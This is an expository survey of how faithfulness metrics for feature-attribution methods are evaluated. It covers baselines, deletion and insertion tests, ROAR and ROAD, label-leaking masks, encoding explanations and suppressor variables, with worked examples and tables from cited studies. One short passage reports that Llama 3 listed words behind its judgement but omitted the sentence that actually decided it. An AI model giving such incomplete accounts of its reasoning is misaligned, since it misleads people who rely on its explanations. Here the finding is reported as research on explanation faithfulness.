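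Picard and colleagues add the noise instead of subtracting it, and state that the plain gradient is optimal. But adding noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the score, so reversing the gradient's ranking gives the smallest deletion area. Their main point still holds, because the best order depends on wᵢxᵢ under one baseline and on wᵢ alone under the other.

For example, let f = 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 5, so the score is 8. The gradient ranks a first, and the gradient times the input ranks b first.

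| Deleted first | Scores, zero baseline | Scores, noise subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| a | 8, 5, 0 | 8, 6.5, 6 |
| b | 8, 3, 0 | 8, 7.5, 6 |

Deleting b first is better under the zero baseline, and deleting a first is better under the noise baseline. Neither map is wrong, because the score is most sensitive to a but gets most of its value from b.

A method can therefore gain an advantage by sharing a baseline with the test. RISE works by covering random parts of an image with zeros, and Petsiuk and colleagues found it best in a deletion test that also set pixels to zero. Blücher and colleagues measured the size of this advantage for Shapley values, the averages over orders that SHAP uses. In a test that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same filling scored 0.47, and those computed with the dataset's average colour scored 0.40. Even the mismatched version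 beat every other kind of method they tried, the best of which scored 0.35. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces pixels with the average colour to avoid matching the black baseline that integrated gradients usually starts from.

### Eleven baselines on ResNet50

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 baselines. The deletion rankings changed so much between baselines that an evaluator could favour particular methods by choosing the right baseline. The insertion rankings, computed from 14,000 explanations, were much more stable.

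This stability doesn't necessarily make the insertion rankings trustworthy. At each step, Picard and colleagues used the network's internal features to measure how far the altered image was from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, while the deletion score came mostly from images still close to the training data. The insertion test starts from an image consisting only of the baseline, so a map scores well if it gets the image out of that state in a few steps. If the same maps do this whatever the baseline, the rankings will agree without showing which features the model relies on in ordinary photographs. On a vision transformer, the deletion rankings were as unstable as on ResNet50, and the insertion rankings were somewhat less stable.

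Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information while keeping the image in distribution. They measured how much information a baseline removed by how far the network's logits shrank. Among the existing baselines, those that removed more information also pushed the image further out of distribution. Most were also not neutral, since ResNet50 often predicted some class with high confidence when the whole image consisted of the baseline.

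Inpainting produces realistic images, but it can restore the evidence that the evaluator meant to delete. For the snow classifier, the correct map highlights the snow. When the evaluator deletes the snow, the inpainting model fills the gap to match what remains, a husky outdoors in winter, so the snow returns and the "wolf" score does not fall. Deleting the dog instead adds even more snow. The deletion test would therefore give a poor score to the map known to be right. Blücher and colleagues are more favourable to inpainting. They found that filling patches with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, affected a vision transformer's outputs and internal features much as dropping the patches did. Both findings can hold, because a realistic image can still contain the evidence that was supposed to be removed. The risk is greatest when a model relies on the background, which is often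 what users want an explanation to reveal.

### Breast scans with four replacements

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the baseline matters on breast MRI scans. They trained a transformer to sort the scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, using 792 of the 1,022 scans in a public dataset, and evaluated explanations on 116 others. They compared seven saliency methods, all of which use the transformer's attention weights, its gradients or both. Two of the seven give the same map whichever class they explain, so Poolpol and colleagues left them out of the baseline comparison.

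They deleted patches in steps of 5% and replaced them in four ways: with "black" or "white" values far outside the range of the test scans, with the darkest value in the scan itself, or by attention masking. The table gives deletion areas for a random map and four of the explanation methods, and smaller areas are better.

| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
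| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, the random map scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. HiResCAM scored slightly worse than the random map. With attention masking, the random map scored 0.512 and the best methods 0.336, a gap about twenty times as large.

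Nearly all of that change comes from the random map. The best methods score about the same in both columns, but covering random patches does far less damage when the model can skip them. Poolpol and colleagues average the scores over the three classes, so a model that gave every masked scan the same output would score one third. All the black-masking scores are close to one third, which suggests that black patches destroyed the prediction regardless of where they were placed.

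Poolpol and colleagues conclude that explanation methods perform much like random maps when the replacement is a fixed intensity, but their results support a narrower claim. Filling patches with the scan's darkest value is also a constant replacement, yet the gap between the best method and random maps was 0.153, compared with 0.176 for attention masking. Using an extreme value seems to reduce this gap more than using a constant one.

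The study also provides better evidence about random maps than about which method is best. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout ranked in the top two under all four replacements, and the differences between them were small. The study tested only one model on one task, and the model classified just 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one. That is right in principle, but a weak model's predictions may be easier to disrupt.

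### Better baselines and a symmetric score

Picard and colleagues propose computing the baseline from the model itself. They search for an image that brings the activations in the network's last layer but one as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer has almost nothing to work with. To keep the image reasonably natural, they fix the strength r of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases φ, which determine where the patterns fall. With h for the network up to that layer and F⁻¹ for the operation that turns frequencies back into pixels, they minimise:

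‖h(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))‖²

The resulting baseline removed information while moving images less far out of distribution than existing baselines did. But the search may not find the best image, and each model needs its own, which complicates comparisons between models. An image that is neutral as a whole may also stop being neutral when an evaluator pastes part of it into a photograph. Removing information with less distribution shift does not establish that the baseline ranks attribution methods correctly.

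Blücher and colleagues keep the ordinary baselines and change the score. Let R be the area that a random ranking gets, on a scale where the original class score is 1. A deletion area D can be at most R better than random, because it cannot go below zero. An insertion area I can be at most 1 − R better. When black patches wreck every prediction, R is small and the deletion test has little room to separate good maps from random ones. Adding the two gains cancels R:

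(R − D) + (I − R) = I − D

Blücher and colleagues call this difference the symmetric relevance gain when both tests use the same baseline. They ranked five attribution methods and a random map under 40 set-ups, combining five baselines, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet50. Deletion produced 17 different rankings and insertion produced 23. The symmetric score produced 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance across set-ups was 0.011 for the deletion score and 0.0005 for the symmetric score.

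Picard and colleagues repeated this with 10 baselines and 12 methods and found the symmetric score as unstable as its two parts. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of baselines that remove a lot of information. That may not be the whole reason, because Blücher and colleagues did include training-set patches, which lowered the class score steeply. Also, 12 methods can be ranked in many more ways than six can. Either way, the symmetric score still depends on the choice of baseline, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports it under two perturbations for this reason. Even if every baseline gave the same ranking, the baselines could all share the same error.

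The two versions of ResNet50 also show why no baseline is safe for every model. They have the same architecture, but one was trained with a more elaborate procedure that included heavily altered images. That version still predicted the original class when a constant colour covered much of the picture, but the standard version did not. An evaluator cannot tell by looking at an altered image how much it differs from the images a particular model was trained on.

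### Making models tolerate missing features

Another remedy is to add altered inputs to the training data. Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers. They paired every training example with a copy that had the same label but kept only 5 to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. In a separate test on inputs with randomly deleted words, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points.

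Training models to cope with missing words also made many explanations score worse. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of words for each input and kept the best. The resulting comprehensiveness was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for the specially trained ones. They argue that unfamiliar inputs make high scores easier to reach, because more easily found words will push the model's confidence to an extreme when removed. But some of the drop may occur because the specially trained models really do depend less on any few words.

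The main limitation is that the training produces a different model, so the method cannot evaluate explanations of a model already in use. A developer willing to deploy the new model can explain it directly. Hase and colleagues do not guarantee that the training removes all influence of the random seed. For models trained in the ordinary way, they recommend attention masking or a mask token, which reduced accuracy less than the alternatives. Averaging over plausible replacement words, which comes closest to the conditional ideal, was often more than ten points worse than the best option.

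Correcting the model's outputs takes less computation than retraining it. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan in which blacking out irrelevant regions changes the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible. Without changing the classifier, they fit a linear correction to its logits, replacing z with Wz + b. This reduced the shift towards particular classes and was often as good as retraining. But the correction is fitted to reproduce the original prediction on an altered scan, even if the alteration removed the tumour. That makes it risky to use in a deletion test, where the score should fall when the evidence is removed. A model's built-in handling of missing features can also make the bias worse, as it did on two medical datasets with XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model.

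Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, train a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing and evaluate explanations on that copy. They never delete a larger share of an input during evaluation than the maximum removed in training, for example 10%. If an attribution map highlights half the image, they delete a random selection from that half, up to the limit. They use the same copy for every attribution method, unlike schemes that retrain the model for each one.

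To test the score, Zheng and colleagues took maps from an established method and replaced growing shares of them with noise, on the assumption that noisier maps are worse. They then compared this order with the order of the deletion scores. A correlation of −1 means that the scores ranked the maps perfectly, and a positive one means that they tended to be better for noisier maps. With Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, the ordinary score's correlation was +0.81. Deleting only part of the highlighted region lowered it to +0.20, and adding the specially trained copy lowered it to −0.60. On a second image dataset, F-Fidelity reached −1, but the ordinary score was already at −0.97 for the same kind of map. F-Fidelity made little difference for text, where the simpler scores already ranked the maps almost perfectly.

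On CIFAR-100, the ordinary score rates noisier maps higher, a serious failure that F-Fidelity mostly corrects. But this check is fairly easy because it tests only whether a score can detect noise added to one method's maps. Choosing between two real methods may require much finer distinctions. F-Fidelity also measures faithfulness to the copy, whose extra training may have changed which features it relies on. If the original model relies only on a patch of snow and the copy has learned to use the animal as well, a map that is faithful to the original could score lower for leaving out the animal.

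## Retraining after deletion, and masks that reveal the label

An older and more expensive test than F-Fidelity trains new models for each attribution method. This is remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It works as follows:

1. Train a model as usual and compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
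2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 30%, with the dataset's average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, with their original labels.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other shares, training several models at each one to average out chance differences.

Under ROAR, an attribution method scores better the more accuracy falls. ROAR gives one result for a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot be used to grade a single map.

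The case for retraining rests on one comparison by Hooker and colleagues, who replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph. The original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new models trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the evidence, and the original model failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

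They also built a dataset with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative, and deleted the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, ROAR found that deleting the pixels ranked highest by popular methods such as gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation reduced the retrained model's accuracy less than deleting random pixels did. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two of its variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps from noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Later work suggests that the shapes of the deleted regions account for part of this ranking.

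### What a new model can learn

Retraining makes the test images resemble the training images, but it also replaces the model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the dataset's key features. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one people wanted to explain.

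For the snow classifier, the correct map highlights the snow. If an evaluator deletes the snow from every photograph and retrains, the new model can learn to tell wolves from huskies by their appearance. Accuracy then stays high, and the correct map gets a poor score. To score well, a map would also have to cover the animals, which the original classifier did not use. ROAR therefore rewards informative features that the model does not use. It also still rewards suppressors, because a model retrained without one cannot cancel the noise either.

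Hooker and colleagues discuss the related problem of features that duplicate each other's information. They expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last duplicate is deleted, and they test several deletion levels to catch the drop. This works if the map ranks the duplicates next to each other, but a faithful map of the snow classifier need not rank the animal second.

### A blank pixel that reveals the label

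The new model can also learn from which pixels were deleted. Suppose an explainer for a cat-and-dog classifier marks the top-left pixel of every cat photograph and the top-right pixel of every dog photograph. Both pixels are blank in every photograph, so their values contain no information. An evaluator can test this explainer by retraining the model on photographs that keep only the marked pixel, or on photographs with that pixel deleted.

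| Test | What distinguishes cats from dogs | New model's accuracy | Score for the explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the marked pixel | Position of the one visible pixel | 100% | Perfect |
| Delete the marked pixel | Position of the hole (and the rest of the photograph) | 100% | Worst possible |

This is label leakage, in which the choice of highlighted features reveals the label regardless of their values. Without retraining, the pixel's position would not help the original classifier, which never learned the code. Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the new model could then learn the code.

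Training can produce such an explainer unintentionally. Some methods train a selector, which picks the features, together with a predictor, which sees only the selected features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two can learn a code in which the choice of features signals the label. In one case, the selector picked a single black background pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and that was enough to predict the digit more than 90% of the time. Hsia and colleagues give a similar example for text, in which the explainer highlights a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative.

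The explainer in the table deserves its bad score in the deletion test, but good maps can get a bad score for the same reason. If a map highlights exactly the cat, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole. A new model can recognise the outline, so accuracy stays high and the map appears to have missed the important pixels.

### Measuring the leak and hiding the holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information. Let C be the label, M the mask (the list of deleted positions) and x′ the altered image. The mutual information I(x′; C) is the amount by which seeing x′ reduces uncertainty about C, and it sets limits on the accuracy a retrained model can reach. It breaks down as:

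I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term on the right is the information that the remaining pixel values add once the mask is known, which is what evaluators want to measure. I(M; C) is the information about the label in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask would still add for someone who had already seen the altered image. If the evaluator fills the removed pixels with one constant colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is zero and everything the mask reveals about the label counts towards the result.

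Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. When the masks came from integrated gradients averaged with SmoothGrad, its accuracy was close to 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second, smaller network identified the pixels filled with the constant colour almost without error.

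Their remedy is to make the holes hard to see. They replace each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four adjacent ones and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, this gives a system of linear equations to solve together. A little random noise stops a network from learning to recognise the averages. To test the effect, they ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and calculated how well the rankings agreed:

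| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least important deleted first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least important deleted first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference to the rankings, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting test remove-and-debias (ROAD). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR. Dropping retraining also means the test is again run on the model being explained. ROAD is a deletion test with a different baseline, so the earlier doubts about baselines apply to it.

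With a constant fill colour and retraining, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of the four integrated-gradients variants when the most important pixels were removed first, but it was the best when they were filled with neighbour averages. Hooker and colleagues had found SmoothGrad no better than random on larger photographs, and masks that reveal the label may partly explain this.

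Filling deleted regions with neighbour averages reduces the leak but does not remove it. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) removes it by drawing masks independently of the image and its class, which makes I(M; C) exactly zero. The masks then no longer depend on the attribution map, but an evaluator can still score the map by checking whether deleting a highly rated patch lowers the output more than deleting a low-rated one.

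### An advantage for blurred maps

Even masks that reveal nothing about the label can differ in how much image information they destroy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; new version 2026) compared two ways of deleting pixels at random from bird photographs. With half of each image deleted, retrained models reached 71% accuracy if the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. Scattered deletions leave most of the picture recognisable because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A map with large, smooth highlights therefore gains an advantage in ROAR that is unrelated to the model.

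Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real attribution methods before running the test. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons, and it improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Among unblurred maps, a measure of roughness accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own method's maps brought the method's ROAR result level with those of the leading methods.

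Song and colleagues use the data processing inequality to argue that blurring cannot add information about the model, because the blur has no access to the model. This is true, but it does not show that blurred maps are less accurate. Reversing a map's ranking, for example, preserves all its information but turns the best order into the worst, and blurring may improve the order by discarding noise. The random rectangles are stronger evidence, since neither kind of random deletion depends on the model. They also cast doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods appeared to delete whole objects, while the others deleted pixels spread more widely over the image.

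Song and colleagues also prove that a map can lose all information about the model and still score better in ROAR. In their example, the label is the result of the first of two coin flips. One map marks whichever coin the model relies on. If the model relies on the second coin, deleting that coin leaves the first visible, and a new model is always right. A map that marks the first coin regardless of the model reduces every new model to 50% accuracy. The example is extreme, because a model that relied on the second coin would be useless. The snow classifier raises the same problem with a model that is accurate on its training data.

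### Explainers that know the answer

An explainer can leak the label through the values of the features it shows, as well as through their positions. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and two tests each give the right answer 80% of the time, independently of each other. A doctor who sees both results can be right at most 80% of the time, because the tests often disagree and the doctor then has to guess. Now suppose an explainer that knows the diagnosis shows the doctor only one result, choosing one that agrees with the diagnosis whenever it can. The displayed result is wrong only when both tests are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. A doctor who relies on that one result is therefore right 96% of the time.

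Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its attributions change with the class it is explaining. LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are all class-dependent. They prove that a class-dependent method can leak in this way if the evaluator tells it the true label, but not that every such method does. In one of their examples, leaving "denies" out of the phrase "denies chest pain" in a hospital note could raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

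They tested ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. To stop the evaluating model from learning a position code, they trained one model on randomly masked inputs and used it to evaluate every method. When they gave the methods the true label, many of the class-dependent ones selected a few features that made that label look more likely than the full set of features did.

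An imperfect evaluating model could produce the same pattern. To check this, Jethani and colleagues used two new methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which favour features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to their values on the full input. These methods do not use the label and provably cannot leak it on average. Their scores were only slightly above the full-input level, so leakage probably explains most of the excess.

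Explaining the predicted class, as most evaluators do, avoids this leak on average. The explanation can still make an individual prediction look more certain than it is, because it may omit evidence for other classes. Methods that consider all the classes had at most a small advantage in this setting. The best of them scored −0.068 on the heart recordings, against −0.069 for Grad-CAM (higher is better), and they lost narrowly on the discharge summaries.

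### When a selection leaks

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a formal definition for explainers that select a subset of features. A selector has no label leakage if learning that it chose these features leaves the label's probabilities unchanged:

p(label | selected values) = p(label | selected values, and the selector chose them)

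Feature leakage is the same idea applied to the values of unselected features. In the paper's example, two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum.

| Features | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | Second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

A first feature of 1 should, by itself, leave the label equally likely to be 1 or 2. But this selector shows the first feature only when both features are 1, so anyone who knows its selection rule can work out the label and both features. On average, it shows 0.75 of the 2 features.

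Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values of the selected features. Their method meets this condition by revealing features in rounds, basing each choice on what it has already revealed and never removing a revealed feature.

The condition is strict enough that most ordinary saliency maps would violate it when cut down to their top features, because whether a pixel is in the top 10% usually depends on the whole image. The condition suits systems that predict from the selected features alone. For a map of an existing model, knowing the size of the leak is more useful than knowing whether there is one.

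### A test for encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, use a similar definition and turn it into a score. They call an explanation encoding if, for some selections, knowing that the explainer made that selection gives information about the label beyond the selected values themselves. The explanation in the cat-and-dog example is encoding because the marked pixels are always blank and their position reveals the animal.

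Some encoding explanations look much more reasonable. Let a, b and c be coin flips. When c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time, and when c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. An explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. A user would conclude that c is irrelevant, although c determines whether a or b predicts the label.

ROAR gives this explainer a perfect score because, once the evaluator deletes the shown feature, the remaining input is unrelated to the label and a new model can do no better than chance. Puli and colleagues prove the same for FRESH, which they describe as removing the selected features instead of masking them.

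EVAL-X, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proposed for detecting codes, does somewhat better. It trains one evaluating model on random masks, then scores an explanation by the average log-probability that model assigns to the correct label when given only the selected values. The best possible score always goes to an explanation that does not encode. In the coin example, that explanation shows c along with the coin that matters and scores −0.33. But if the explainer may show only one feature, the encoding explainer scores −0.44, which is higher than the −0.61 for a non-encoding explainer that always shows feature a.

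Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, and call the result STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(selection; label | selected values)

The penalty is zero only if the explanation does not encode. With α set to 20, the mutual information of about 0.10 in the coin example lowers the encoding explainer's score to about −2.5. Guessing between two equally likely labels gives −0.69. If the estimates are exact, an explanation that does not encode cannot score lower than that, so a lower score suggests encoding.

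The experiment tested the three metrics on images made of four patches. The two on the left showed a colour, and the two on the right each showed a cat or a dog. The colour determined which animal patch set the label. Higher scores are better in every column, and the highest possible ROAR score is 0.69.

| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal picture that matters | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
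| Bottom-right patch every time | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Patch whose position encodes the label (encoding) | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Patch that best supports the likely label (encoding) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Animal picture that matters, without the colour (encoding) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR penalises the position code because the location of the removed input reveals the label, but it rates the other two encoding explanations as highly as the complete explanation. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69. It also detected encoding in REAL-X, a method that Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues designed to avoid it. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always selected the relevant animal picture and left out the colour.

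Puli and colleagues found the same behaviour in Llama 3, a language model. They gave it film reviews whose last sentence sometimes told the reader to swap two adjectives, and asked it to list every word it had used to judge the film. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was right. Its explanations scored −2.78.

Hsia and colleagues make a different criticism of EVAL-X. They generated explanations for film reviews from the classifier's predicted label alone, by picking the ten words in each review most typical of that label. EVAL-X's evaluating model was right 83.7% of the time on these words, and 92.4% of the time with a hundred words, almost matching the classifier's own 92.5%. The high scores reflect a real association between the words and the label, but the method used no information about how the classifier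 reached its answer, which makes EVAL-X a poor measure of faithfulness.

STRIPE-X has the same limitation. Puli and colleagues note that one can apply it to a model by replacing the true labels with the model's own outputs, though it then depends on estimated probabilities that may be wrong. Even then, it would detect only whether a selection hides information, so an explainer that marks the bottom-right patch of every image would pass, regardless of which patches the model relies on.

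## Why a feature independent of the target can raise the score

Unnatural baselines and masks that reveal the label are faults in how evaluators remove features, so better removal methods can reduce both. But highlighting a suppressor, such as age in the blood pressure example, can raise an explanation's score even when the removal works perfectly. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, write that popular faithfulness metrics "incentivize attribution to such features". They support this with two small examples that can be checked by hand.

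### A perfect model that needs an unrelated feature

The argument began in brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two sensors on a person's head. The target y is 1 or −1, depending on the experimental condition. The first sensor picks up this signal together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

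x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

f = x₁ − x₂ = y

The second sensor carries no information about y, so a classifier that used it alone could only guess. If d is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a classifier that used only x₁ would be right 84% of the time. The model f is always right, and it gives the two sensors weights of equal size, 1 and −1.

Researchers often read such weights as a map of where the relevant brain activity occurs. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who did so might cut in the wrong place. The two weights imply only that at least one of the sensors contains the signal. Researchers can make the same mistake about timing. A classifier may detect a response to a stimulus by subtracting the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it, which puts a large weight on a period before the response began.

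The weights also depend on units. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general version in which each feature can contain the disturbance at a different strength. If the second sensor records the heartbeat at a tenth of the strength, its weight must be −10 to cancel the heartbeat, and a map of the weights would make this uninformative sensor look ten times as important as the first. Units don't affect a deletion test with a baseline of zero, because deleting x₂ removes its weight times its value, which is −d at either strength.

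Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a test for diabetes, although the doctor asked them not to. The blood glucose reading G depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0):

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

Breakfast is independent of diabetes in this example, but it affects how to interpret a glucose reading. Under the probabilities that Martin and Haufe assume, a reading of 133 after a breakfast of 30 units means the probability of diabetes is about 99%. After a breakfast of 100 units, the same reading means the probability is below 1%, because the food accounts for the glucose. A good model therefore lowers its estimate when breakfast is large, and Shapley values give a large breakfast negative importance, as if it protected against diabetes.

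In causal inference, glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. The causes are independent in the whole population but dependent among patients with the same glucose reading. Martin and Haufe treat suppression as another name for this effect.

### When the noise cancels only in part

Wilming and colleagues analyse a version in which the two features share only some of their noise:

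x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The target y is again 1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with mean zero, variances s₁² and s₂², and correlation c. Since y does not appear in x₂, x₂ is independent of the target for any c.

The most accurate classifier possible predicts the sign of f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with these weights:

w₁ = α

w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂

α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

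The best estimate of η₁ from η₂ is (cs₁/s₂)η₂, so the classifier subtracts from x₁ the part of its noise that x₂ predicts. The factor α only scales the weights so that their squares sum to 1. The suppressor gets a weight of zero only if the noise terms are uncorrelated.

To imitate a deletion test, Wilming and colleagues set one weight to zero and calculate how much the mean squared difference between y and f rises. For a linear model, this is the same as replacing the feature with zero. The error of the full model is:

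(1 − w₁)² + w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + 2w₁w₂cs₁s₂

The first term arises because the model multiplies the signal by w₁ instead of 1, and the other three are the variance of the noise that remains. Deleting x₂ removes the last two terms. With the optimal weights, these equal α²c²s₁² and −2α²c²s₁², which add up to −α²c²s₁². Without them, the error rises by:

α²c²s₁²

The rise is positive whenever the noise terms are correlated, because c²s₁² is the part of x₁'s noise variance that x₂ can predict. Deleting x₁ instead raises the error by 2α − α² + α²s₁²(2c² − 1).

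The table below uses s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, for which these formulas give weights of 0.70 and −0.71. The accuracies are not in the paper, but they follow from the same assumptions.

| Input | Squared error | Rise in error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.23 | | 96.9% |
| x₂ deleted | 0.48 | 0.25 | 86.8% |
| x₁ deleted | 1.25 | 1.02 | 50% |

Shuffling a feature's values among the examples, as permutation importance does, gives increases of 0.51 for x₂ and 1.91 for x₁. The increase for x₂ is exactly twice that from deletion, because shuffling removes the correction and also adds unrelated noise.

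### What happens on a single input

Wilming and colleagues calculate averages over all inputs, but deletion and insertion tests score one explanation at a time. The following example, which is not part of their analysis, uses the two-sensor model f = x₁ − x₂ with y = 1, d = −3 and a baseline of zero, so x₁ = −2, x₂ = −3 and f = 1.

| Order | Deletion scores | Insertion scores |
|---|---|---|
| x₂, x₁ | 1, −2, 0 | 0, 3, 1 |
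| x₁, x₂ | 1, 3, 0 | 0, −2, 1 |

The order that starts with the suppressor, x₂, does better on both tests. On this input the disturbance is so strong that the first sensor, x₁, points to the wrong class on its own, and the model gets the right answer only because x₂ corrects for the disturbance. Deleting x₂ lowers the model's score by 3, while deleting x₁ raises it by 2.

For inputs with y = 1, deleting x₂ leaves a score of 1 + d and deleting x₁ leaves −d. The tests therefore reward ranking the suppressor first whenever d is below −½. If d is standard normal, this happens for 31% of these inputs and, by symmetry, for 31% of those with y = −1. The share rises toward one half, without reaching it, as the disturbance gets stronger. It would be 43% if the heartbeat were three times as strong. In the version with partly shared noise, the share is 26% with the numbers in the earlier table.

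This affects which attribution methods do well. Occlusion and integrated gradients, both with a baseline of zero, give −2 to x₁ and 3 to x₂ on this input, which is the order the tests prefer. A method that satisfied the statistical association property would give x₂ nothing and rank x₁ first on every input. The average areas for the two-sensor model, calculated with straight lines between the points, are as follows:

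| Ranking | Deletion area ↓ | Insertion area ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first on every input | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| x₂ first on every input | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| By effect on this input's score | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Always ranking the informative feature first scores much better than always ranking the suppressor, x₂, first. A method scores better still if it ranks x₂ first only on the inputs where x₂ matters more to the output. A developer who chose between methods by their deletion or insertion areas would therefore reject the one that ignores suppressors.

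### Outranking a feature that is informative

With only two features, one could object that the suppressor still comes second on average. A further calculation, which is also not in the papers, adds a weakly informative third feature to the version with partly shared noise:

x₃ = 0.2y + independent noise with variance 1

The best classifier using all three features is 97.0% accurate. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points accuracy falls when an evaluator replaces a feature with zero or trains the best possible classifier without it.

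| Feature | Accuracy on its own | Lost when set to zero | Lost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (informative) | 86.8% | 46.3 | 39.0 |
| x₂ (suppressor) | 50% | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| x₃ (weakly informative) | 57.9% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

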